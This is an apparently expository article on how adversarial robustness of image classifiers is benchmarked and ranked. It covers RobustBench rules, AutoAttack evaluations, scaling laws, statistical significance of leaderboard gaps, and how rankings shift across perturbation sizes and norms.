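RobustBench uses CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. In the infinity norm, $\epsilon$ is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an L2 table, with $\epsilon = 0.5$. Each table needs a single size because scores at different sizes are not comparable. Croce and colleagues took these sizes from earlier researchers, who chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball.

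Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too long, so every network is tested on the same random sample of 5,000. Networks may resize or crop the images differently, but the limit stays at 4/255 at every resolution because the infinity norm limits the change to each pixel value separately.

The table accepts only networks that a standard attack can test reliably.

| Excluded networks | Reason |
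|---|---|
| Those with zero gradients for most inputs, for example because they round the pixel values | Gradient attacks have nothing to follow, and attacks that need no gradients usually find fewer errors |
| Those that behave randomly | An image may get a different prediction on each run, so robust accuracy needs another definition, and the gradients are noisy |
| Those that run an optimisation loop before answering | Computing a gradient through the loop is very expensive or very difficult |

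Testing such a defence properly requires an attack designed for it, so the test would not be standard. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may discourage research on the excluded designs, and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear.

New entries need a public paper, and their developers must share the trained weights so that the maintainers can run the test themselves. The figures developers report themselves have often been much too high. Four published defences in the CIFAR-10 table have a robust accuracy below 2%.

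The maintainers run AutoAttack and invite anyone to submit a stronger evaluation. The table ranks classifiers by "best known robust accuracy", the lowest figure from any evaluation, because it is the tightest known upper bound on true robust accuracy.

AutoAttack also gives a warning if Square Attack, its only gradient-free attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a defence whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.4%.

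### Current standings

The network with the CIFAR-10 record is a WideResNet from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). WideResNets are a common type of convolutional network, and their names include their depth and width. These were the top seven entries on RobustBench at 8/255 in April 2026.

| Rank | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
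|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | Rank 1 with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, a robust and an ordinary network combined | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
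| 7 | Rank 4 with MeanSparse added | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

MeanSparse is an operator that developers add to a trained network. It removes small variations in the network's internal features around their average values, which makes gradients less useful to an attacker. The stronger evaluation kept the operator when computing predictions but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Under this evaluation, both MeanSparse entries fell below the networks they were built on.

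The choice of column therefore changes which classifier ranks first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the same entries by AutoAttack accuracy alone and names the MeanSparse network, at 75.28%, as the most robust. The best known accuracy is a better basis for ranking because it includes errors that AutoAttack missed.

On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the leading network at 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. MeanSparse lost first place there too, when its robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the highest AutoAttack score that Bunzel lists is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. That network also uses MeanSparse, so its AutoAttack score may be too high as well.

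### How the CIFAR-10 record rose

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scores 44.04% on RobustBench. By 2019 the record was 59.53%, set by a network that was also trained on unlabelled images from outside CIFAR-10. The record rose to 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024.

Additional training images account for much of this rise. The table compares networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16.

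| Year | Additional training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two networks from 2020 come from the same paper, and the extra images added almost 9 points. Without extra images, the best score for this architecture had risen only to 57.61% by 2022. The synthetic images came from image generators, mostly diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Their quality matters as well as their number: 50 million images from the 2023 generator gave a better result than 100 million from an older one. The training methods also differed, so the images may not account for all of that gain.

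Wu, Song and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, training the same network on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% when it was trained on only the CIFAR-10 training images and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

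A larger model also helps, but less. In the 2020 paper, replacing a WideResNet-28-10 with the much larger WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87% when both were trained with additional real images.

### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how these factors combine. They adversarially trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted the test loss under attack with a formula of the form

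$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, which the researchers measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between synthetic and real images. An FID of zero means that the two sets have the same statistics.

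Training computation is roughly proportional to $N\times D$, so for a fixed amount of computation the formula gives the best network size and number of images. With good synthetic images, the best $N$ grows as the 0.48 power of computation and the best $D$ as the 0.52 power. With ten times the computation, it is therefore best to use a network about three times as large and slightly more than three times as many images.

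By this standard, the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, with the same amount of computation. The smaller network's robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet-70-16. They used more computation for their record network, training it on 500 million images, including repeats, with over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

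The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. With perfect-quality images and $10^{25}$ operations, the predicted loss is 0.53, of which 0.48 would remain at any scale. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues measured human accuracy at about 90%, and they estimated that matching it would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record network used. A second formula they tried, which also covers perfect images, gave a similar limit.

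This is a very long extrapolation from one type of network, so the exact limit is uncertain. The finding that further scaling brings small gains for large increases in compute requires much less extrapolation. Better designs could change the constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better architectures and training algorithms.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy with a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. RobustBench did not list this network in April 2026. The smaller of their two transformers reached 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs, and the larger reached 72.17% after the same number. An epoch is normally one pass over as many images as the original training set contains. Training the smaller transformer for 6,000 epochs raised its robust accuracy to 72.52%, and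 the larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher figure of 76.4% robust accuracy, with 91.9% clean accuracy. Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares each image's features with typical features for each class. These typical features depend partly on the other images in the batch, so the prediction for an image can change with the batch. Wang acknowledges that the design also obscures gradients, and so tested it with a special attack procedure. On the original network, that procedure gave 74.1% robust accuracy and AutoAttack gave 73.71%, so the special procedure apparently missed some errors even on an ordinary network. The 76.4% is therefore not comparable with the scores on RobustBench.

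### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, but it does not give the clean accuracy that the same architecture reaches without adversarial training. In July 2026, Bunzel added this comparison for 186 robust networks from four RobustBench tables. Where an architecture had no published figure, Bunzel used the figure for a similar architecture, so the table also gives the results for exact matches alone.

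| Table | Robust networks | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity norm, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, infinity norm, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, infinity norm, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 networks) |

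These averages include many older networks, and the best recent ones lose less clean accuracy. The 2023 WideResNet-70-16 has a clean accuracy of 93.25% on CIFAR-10, which is 2.1 points below the 95.34% of its closest ordinary match, a smaller WideResNet. But the robust network was trained with 50 million synthetic images that the ordinary one did not have, and with equal training data the difference would probably be larger. The loss on ImageNet also looks smaller than it would with better training recipes for the ordinary networks, because Bunzel used figures from an older one.

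The best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 99.5%, and robust networks are on average 12.0 points less accurate. More than a third of that gap disappears when the networks compared have similar architectures, so that part is not due to adversarial training.

### When one network is more accurate and the other more robust

A network with both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than another is the better choice on these measures, but often neither network leads on both. For example, MixedNUTS has 1.51 points more clean accuracy than the CIFAR-10 leader but 4.00 points less robust accuracy. Bunzel avoids combining the two measures into one score because any such score hides the trade-off.

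Someone who has to choose a network must still weigh them, and one way is to estimate how often attacks will happen. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker who always finds a successful perturbation if one exists, and the rest are unperturbed. The network's overall accuracy is then

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

which equals clean accuracy minus $q$ times the boundary error. For MixedNUTS and the CIFAR-10 leader, the two totals are equal when $q=1.51/(1.51+4.00)$, or 27%. MixedNUTS is right more often if attacks are rarer than that.

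| Network with higher clean accuracy | Network with higher robust accuracy | Equal at |
|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 leader | $q$ = 27% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 leader | $q$ = 90% |
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 leader | $q$ = 1.5% |

On CIFAR-100, RobustBench ranks MixedNUTS third. Its robust accuracy is 41.80%, less than a point below the leader's, and its clean accuracy is 83.08%, almost 8 points above the leader's. For most uses it would be the better network despite its lower rank. The ordinary WideResNet, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, is the better choice only if attacks are very rare.

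The calculation weights all errors equally. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the first break-even point falls from 27% to 3.6%, so a hospital and a photo-sorting app could reasonably choose different networks from the same table.

### Sampling error

Robust accuracy on a test set is an estimate, just as clean accuracy is. For a robust accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

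$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of sampling error is ±0.9 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and ±2.8 points on a sample of 1,000. For a 60% score on RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images, it is ±1.4 points. The randomness in AutoAttack matters much less. When Croce and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds on each of four networks, the standard deviation was below 0.02 points for every network.

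These margins apply to each score separately. Two networks on the same leaderboard are tested on the same images, so an unusually hard test set lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. A paired test accounts for this by using only the images that one network classifies correctly under attack and the other does not.

Suppose two networks score 70.4% and 70.0% on 10,000 images. Both survive on 6,520 images and both fail on 2,480. Of the remaining 1,000, only the first survives on 520 and only the second on 480. If the networks were equally robust, each of these 1,000 images would be equally likely to favour either one. The number favouring the first would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}/2$, or 15.8. The observed 520 is 1.26 standard deviations above the mean. Equally robust networks would differ by at least this much about 21% of the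 time, so the lead is not statistically significant.

This calculation is called McNemar's test. The corresponding 95% interval for the lead is about −0.2 to 1.0 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would make the interval about twice as wide.

Whether a lead is significant depends on how often the networks disagree. If they disagreed on only 300 images, 170 against 130, the lead would still be 0.4 points, but it would now be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. A 40-image lead is significant only if the networks disagree on fewer than about 416 images. Leaderboards publish only total scores, so readers usually can't run this test.

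With 10,000 images, a lead of at least 1.96 points is significant however often the networks disagree. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network leads their smaller one by 2.12 points, so that lead is significant. The networks ranked fourth and fifth differ by 0.38 points, so their order is uncertain without the image-by-image results.

A statistically significant difference between two trained networks applies only to those networks and the attacks used to test them. It does not show that one training method is better than the other, because retraining either network with a different random seed would change its score. To compare the methods, researchers need to train several networks with each.

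### Adaptation to the attack and the test set

When many networks are compared on one test set, the highest score tends to overstate that network's robustness. Suppose 20 networks are equally robust and each pair disagrees on 1,000 of the 10,000 images. Their scores then differ only by luck, and the highest will on average be about 0.4 points above the mean of all 20. Scoring the top network again on a new test set would remove this advantage.

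Developers can add to the problem by using test scores to choose training settings. Wu and colleagues held out no training images for validation and compared settings by test accuracy under AutoAttack. They tried five values of the setting that balances clean and robust accuracy, and these gave scores between 70.69% and 71.31%. The chosen value beat the next best by 0.09 percentage points, or nine images. Picking the best of five can have inflated the score only slightly, but a project may make many such choices. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to losses on the CIFAR-10 test set, then used those laws to choose the size of their networks.

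There is some evidence that this has not distorted the overall ranking. Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy on three other image sets with the same classes as CIFAR-10, including CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble the original test set. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally had higher robust accuracy on the other sets too. But the networks differed widely, and a strong overall correlation is weak evidence for the order of two networks half a point apart. The comparison also predates the current leaders.

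Adaptation to AutoAttack has had larger effects. The additional attacks on RobustBench have lowered AutoAttack's score by at most 0.13 points for adversarially trained networks of standard design, but by much more for networks with unusual added components. A network with a block based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once evaluators also tried adversarial images made for the network it was built on. The drop put it in sixteenth place instead of fifth.

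The original network has a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the addition seemed to gain almost 5 points, but under a stronger attack it ended more than 2 points behind. The apparent improvements of both MeanSparse entries on CIFAR-10 and the one on CIFAR-100 also disappeared under a stronger attack. This can happen without the developers intending it, because researchers who try many components and publish those that raise the AutoAttack score will select some that only make the attack less effective. Wang's new last layer is also an addition to an existing network, which is another reason to be cautious about its 76.4%.

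Researchers can also tune attacks to particular networks. Croce and colleagues noted that researchers usually tested new attacks on the same two sets of public networks, from Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack led the second best by 0.03 percentage points, or three images. An attack tuned to gain those three images may be no better on other networks, so RobustBench also provides a public collection of more than 80 networks for testing new attacks.

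## How rankings change with perturbation size and norm

MixedNUTS has a higher clean accuracy than the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, but a lower robust accuracy at 8/255. Clean accuracy is robust accuracy at an $\epsilon$ of zero, so their ranking reverses somewhere between 0 and 8/255. A leaderboard that tests only these two sizes cannot show at which $\epsilon$ this happens.

### The robustness curve

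Robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs whose minimum distance is greater than $\epsilon$. If $D$ is the minimum distance of a randomly chosen input, the robustness curve is the function

$$A(\epsilon)=P(D>\epsilon)$$

The curve starts at clean accuracy, because $D$ is zero for every input that the classifier already gets wrong, and it never rises.

Suppose a test set has four images with minimum distances of 0, 2, 4 and 10, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is 75% for $\epsilon$ below 2/255, then 50% up to 4/255, 25% up to 10/255, and zero after that. A test at 8/255 gives 25%. It would also give 25% if the distances were 0, 7, 7 and 9, although two of the images would then be much harder to attack.

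### How the order changed in 2020

Risse and colleagues measured the curves of five CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in how they were trained. Each had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives their robust error under a PGD attack in the infinity norm.

| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
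| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| KW | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR + AT | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR-UNIV | 54% | 74% | 91% |

KW is Wong and Kolter's certified training method. MMR adds a penalty that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. MMR + AT combines this penalty with adversarial training, and MMR-UNIV applies it in the L1 and L-infinity norms at once.

Of the four robust methods, adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. At 8/255 it is only one percentage point behind the third-best method, a gap that a slightly better attack could reverse, but it is 19 points behind KW. The KW network's error rises much more slowly, from 43% to 73%. Adversarial training would therefore look best in a test at 1/255 alone, and KW would look best in a test at only 4/255 or 8/255.

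These networks are small and old. The best of them correctly classifies 27% of images at 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the current RobustBench leader, so the table is weak evidence about which training method is best today.

The curves can also show when training fits one perturbation size too closely. Risse and colleagues plotted the errors of MMR + AT networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Both networks were trained for an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, and both curves change slope at about that size. They suggest this may be a sign of overfitting. If training moves the decision boundary until many images are just over 0.1 away from it, the error at 0.1 is low, but a slightly larger perturbation fools the network on all those images.

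### Any order is possible

Risse and colleagues also proved that there is no limit to how often two curves can cross. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of perfectly accurate classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower robust error at every size in one set and the second at every size in the other. For example, one classifier could have the lower robust error at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255, and the other at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255.

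The construction uses inputs on a number line. In units of 1/255, classifier A switches from "negative" to "positive" at −20, and classifier B does so at +20. All the negative inputs are below −20 and all the positive ones are above +20, so both classifiers are correct on every unperturbed input. With a small $\epsilon$, an attacker can fool A only on negative inputs and B only on positive ones. We can therefore choose A's curve by where we place the negative inputs, and B's separately by where we place the positive ones.

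Suppose half the data are negative inputs, with 10% of the data at a distance of 1 from A's threshold, 20% at 3, and 20% at 9. The other half are positive inputs, with 20% of the data at a distance of 1 from B's threshold, 20% at 6, and 10% at 9.

| $\epsilon$ | Robust error of A | Robust error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 10% | 20% |
| 4/255 | 30% | 20% |
| 8/255 | 30% | 40% |

Classifier A is more robust than classifier B at perturbation sizes 2/255 and 8/255, but less robust at 4/255. The theorem lets us choose the data as well as the classifiers, so it does not show that networks trained on real photographs behave this way. It does show that the results at a few sizes do not, in general, determine the result at another.

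In 2019 and 2020, researchers rarely checked whether the ranking of classifiers changed with perturbation size. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in those years. Twelve gave results for a single perturbation size, five for a handful, and five for a wide range. Three of the papers covering a wide range analysed randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for every input anyway.

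### Thirty networks at ten perturbation sizes

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They ranked the networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted in rank by at least five places over the range of sizes. Under the infinity norm, all ten ImageNet networks shifted by at least two places.

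Changes in rank can exaggerate changes in robustness, because many of the networks have similar scores. At the standard L2 perturbation size of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 networks in 8th and 13th place are only 3.1 points apart, so a small change in accuracy can move a network five places. Ranks also mean little at sizes where almost every network has failed.

Some of the ranking changes are large, however. Scionis and colleagues label the CIFAR-10 networks C1 to C20. At an L2 perturbation size of 0.5, C9 has an accuracy of 58.9% and C19 has 71.1%. Their curves cross at a larger size, beyond which C9 is more accurate.

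### The area under the curve

One way to rank networks without choosing an $\epsilon$ is to measure the area under each curve of robust accuracy. This area equals the mean minimum distance. An image with a minimum distance of $D$ counts as correct for every $\epsilon$ from 0 to $D$ and as wrong after that, so on its own it would give a curve with a height of 1 and a width of $D$. The curve for the test set is the average of these rectangles, and its area is the average of their widths:

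$$\int_0^\infty A(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\int_0^\infty P(D>\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\mathbb{E}[D]$$

For the four images with distances of 0, 2, 4 and 10, the curve has a height of 0.75 over a width of 2, then 0.5 over a width of 2, then 0.25 over a width of 6. The area under it is 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 4, which equals the mean of the four distances.

Scionis and colleagues turn the area into a score called the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest minimum distance that any network in the pool achieves. These distances give an upper curve, the defense frontier, and the index of a network $f$ is

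$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\text{area under the curve of }f}{\text{area under the defense frontier}}$$

Suppose network A has minimum distances of 2 and 8 on two images, and B has 5 and 3. The frontier takes the larger distance on each image, 5 and 8, which gives a mean of 6.5. A's mean is 5, or 77% of the frontier's, so its index is 77%. B's mean is 4, which gives an index of 62%.

The index ranks networks by their mean minimum distance, because the denominator is the same for every network in the pool. Adding a very robust network to the pool can lower the other networks' indices, but it cannot change their order. The distances come from the 12,000-query attack ensembles, so a better attack could change the ranking. With 4,000 queries, the order was the same in six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, and almost the same in the other two.

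### The network that is first at 4/255 and fourth by area

The table compares the two rankings for the top six ImageNet networks in the infinity norm. The other four networks are in the same order in both rankings.

| Network | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 | Rank | Defense Optimality Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | 53.9% | 1 | 75.0% | 4 |
| I9 | 53.8% | 2 | 83.9% | 1 |
| I10 | 53.0% | 3 | 82.0% | 2 |
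| I4 | 51.3% | 4 | 79.5% | 3 |
| I2 | 46.0% | 5 | 65.9% | 6 |
| I1 | 45.2% | 6 | 74.1% | 5 |

I3 leads I9 by one image in 1,000 at the standard size, which is effectively a tie. I9 is well ahead on area, since its mean minimum distance is 12% larger. I1 is almost nine points behind I3 at 4/255 but has nearly the same area.

Scionis and colleagues plot the curves of I1 and I3, which cross beyond 4/255, and describe this as the only crossing they observed in the infinity norm. But I3 must also cross I9, I10 and I4, because it is ahead of all three at 4/255 and has a smaller area under its curve than any of them. The scores do not show exactly where these crossings occur. If I3 stayed ahead of I9 at every size above 4/255, I9 would have to lead by at least 5.7 points on average at the smaller sizes, then lose that lead by 4/255. It seems more likely that I3's accuracy falls faster than I9's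 after 4/255, as it does in the comparison with I1.

The ranking also changes on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, C4 and C19 tie for first with 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and C6 is third with 66.5%. By area, C6 is first with an index of 87.7%, about four points ahead of C4 and C19.

### Inputs that are already wrong

Fawzi used a similar average in 2015, the mean L2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. An image that the network already misclassifies has a minimum distance of zero, so it adds nothing to the area. But it adds a positive amount to Fawzi's average, which ignores the true label and uses the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes.

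Reversing every prediction of a two-class classifier that is always right leaves its decision boundary in place, so Fawzi's measure does not change. But the area under the robustness curve falls to zero, because every prediction is now wrong.

Göpfert and colleagues defined a matching margin curve, which plots the share of inputs whose prediction changes somewhere within $\epsilon$, regardless of their labels. If the norm is L2, the area between this curve and 100% is Fawzi's measure. The two averages are close for a network with few clean errors, but they could differ considerably for the KW network in the table from 2020, whose error on clean images is at most 43% but may be close to that.

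### What an area hides

Two networks with the same area can be robust at different sizes. Suppose one has a minimum distance of 4/255 on every image, while another has 0.5/255 on half the images and 12/255 on the rest. The second has the larger mean, 6.25/255 compared with 4/255, but at a perturbation size of 2/255 it is right on only half the images, while the first is right on all of them. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise anyone choosing between two networks to consider which perturbation sizes matter for their use.

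An average distance also gives the most weight to images that are already hard to attack. In the extreme case, a classifier always predicts "cat". No perturbation can make it misclassify a picture of a cat, so the minimum distance for those pictures is infinite, and so is the mean. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% at every $\epsilon$, which describes the classifier much better.

This problem also arises in randomized smoothing, where researchers often compare methods by the average certified radius, counting wrong predictions as zero. This is the area under the curve of certified accuracy, so it is a lower bound on the mean minimum distance. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that methods can easily raise this average through the wrong improvements. Raising the winning class's share of the vote from 99% to 99.9%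 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from zero to 76%.

To test the effect, they trained a network to neglect difficult images. Partway through training, they discarded the images that the network usually got wrong under noise and showed it the easiest remaining ones more often. They also searched for noise that would still fool it on those images. The table compares this method with plain training on noisy images, both on CIFAR-10 with a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.5.

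| Training | Average radius | Certified at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The second network had the highest average radius of the seven methods that Sun and colleagues compared at this noise level. But it was more than nine percentage points less accurate than the first without any perturbation, and it was still less accurate at a radius of 0.25. It did improve on the first at large radii, but the average doesn't show the accuracy it lost at smaller ones.

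The average can depend on how much computation the evaluator uses. Sun and colleagues considered two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with $\sigma = 1$. One always gives the same answer, and the other wins 90% of the votes on every image.

| Noisy samples per image | Average radius, always the same answer | Average radius, 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
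| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice. With more than 200 samples, the useless classifier stays ahead, because the radius that a unanimous vote allows grows with the number of samples. Sun and colleagues also looked at ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with customised models. Seven relied on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

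### When one size is the better choice

If there is good reason to think an attacker can change each pixel by at most 4/255, accuracy at 4/255 is the right measure, and it doesn't matter which network does better at 10/255. For certificates, Sun and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the radius of interest first and then looking for the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

If the limit is uncertain but has a plausible maximum $E$, we can stop the area at $E$:

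$$\frac1E\int_0^E A(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(D,E)]}{E}$$

This is the network's accuracy against an attacker whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $E$. For the images with distances of 0, 2, 4 and 10 and an $E$ of 8, it is (0 + 2 + 4 + 8)/(4 × 8), or 44%. Each distance is capped at $E$, so the classifier that always answers "cat" scores 10% again. Someone who expects mostly small perturbations can give the small sizes more weight.

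The choice of perturbation size, or of how to weight several sizes, affects the ranking only if the two networks' curves cross in the range of interest. If one network is ahead at every size up to $E$, it is also ahead by any weighted average over those sizes. Plotting both curves is therefore a sensible first step, and minimum-norm attacks provide the data without extra computation.

### Rankings under different norms

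At the same $\epsilon$, the infinity-norm ball contains the L2 ball, which contains the L1 ball. As Göpfert and colleagues point out, a classifier's robust error at a given $\epsilon$ is therefore highest in the infinity norm, so if it is low there, it is also low in L2 and L1. In practice this guarantees very little, because the standard $\epsilon$ differs so much between norms. On CIFAR-10, it is 8/255 (about 0.03) in the infinity norm, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1.

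At these sizes, none of the balls contains another, so a network may resist attacks in one norm but not in another. An L2 attacker can change a single colour value by 0.5, which is about 16 times the infinity-norm limit. An infinity-norm attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, and the L2 norm of that change is more than three times the L2 limit.

The table shows how five CIFAR-10 networks rank on the Defense Optimality Index in each norm, among the 20 that Scionis and colleagues tested.

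| Network | Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | Infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | infinity norm | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and infinity norm | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The most robust network in the infinity norm ranks in the bottom half of the table in every other norm. C9 was trained against perturbations in three norms together, but ranks only 15th in the infinity norm.

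The effect of the training norm is clearest in C10 and C11, two networks of the same architecture from the same paper. C10 was trained in the infinity norm and C11 in L2. Under AutoAttack at the standard sizes, C10 is 13.5 points ahead in the infinity norm (57.6% against 44.1%). C11 is 11.4 points ahead in L2 (77.1% against 65.7%) and 37.8 points ahead in L1 (43.1% against 5.3%). A leaderboard that covers only the infinity norm would rank C10 above C11 and would not show that C10 fails almost completely in L1.

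The ImageNet rankings agree much better across norms. I4, I9 and I10 are in the top four in every norm. All ten ImageNet networks were trained in the infinity norm, which probably explains much of the agreement, so the agreement is weak evidence that the norm matters less for larger images.

Risse and colleagues found a similar reversal between two of their small networks, MMR-UNIV and an MMR + AT network trained for L2. The L2-trained network was more robust than MMR-UNIV to perturbations of 2/255 in the infinity norm, but less robust to perturbations of 0.1 in L2, the size it was trained for. Both sizes are typical of the literature, and a reader who saw results for only one would have no way to tell that the other reversed the order.

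### One score for several norms

Researchers combine norms in two main ways. The union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly throughout all the balls. With minimum distances $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_\infty$ in the three norms and a limit for each, it is

$$A_{\text{union}}=P(D_1>\epsilon_1,\ D_2>\epsilon_2,\ D_\infty>\epsilon_\infty)$$

The alternative is to average the three robust accuracies. The average assumes an attacker who picks a norm at random without looking at the image, while the union assumes one who picks the most harmful norm for each image. An attacker who had to use the same norm for the whole test set would choose the one with the lowest accuracy. Choosing a norm for each image is at least as harmful, so union accuracy is never above the lowest of the three accuracies, which is never above their average.

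A classifier can have a higher average accuracy across norms than another and still do very badly in one of them. Under AutoAttack at the standard perturbation sizes, C6's accuracy is 9.1% in L1, 64.2% in L2 and 66.5% in the infinity norm, and C9's is 41.3%, 58.9% and 35.5%. C6 has the higher average, 46.6% against 45.2%, but its union accuracy can be at most 9.1%, while C9's could be as high as 35.5%.

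*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods of training networks to resist perturbations in several norms at once. S2O is a penalty on correlations between a network's weights, which the paper adds to a 2024 method by Jiang and Singh. All the networks are small ones of the ResNet-18 type, and accuracy is measured on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The smaller perturbation sizes are 2/255 in the infinity norm and 0.5 in L2, and the larger ones are 8/255 and 1.5. The L1 size is 12 in both sets. The paper reports union accuracy but not the average across norms, which can be calculated from its scores for each norm.

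| Method | Average, smaller sizes | Union, smaller sizes | Average, larger sizes | Union, larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and others, 2022 | 64.3% | 55.4% | 39.8% | 25.5% |
| Tramèr and others, 2019 | 64.0% | 56.4% | 43.0% | 35.6% |
| Jiang and Singh, 2024 | 65.8% | 59.1% | 43.9% | 37.1% |
| Jiang and Singh with S2O | 66.3% | 59.9% | 44.5% | 37.5% |

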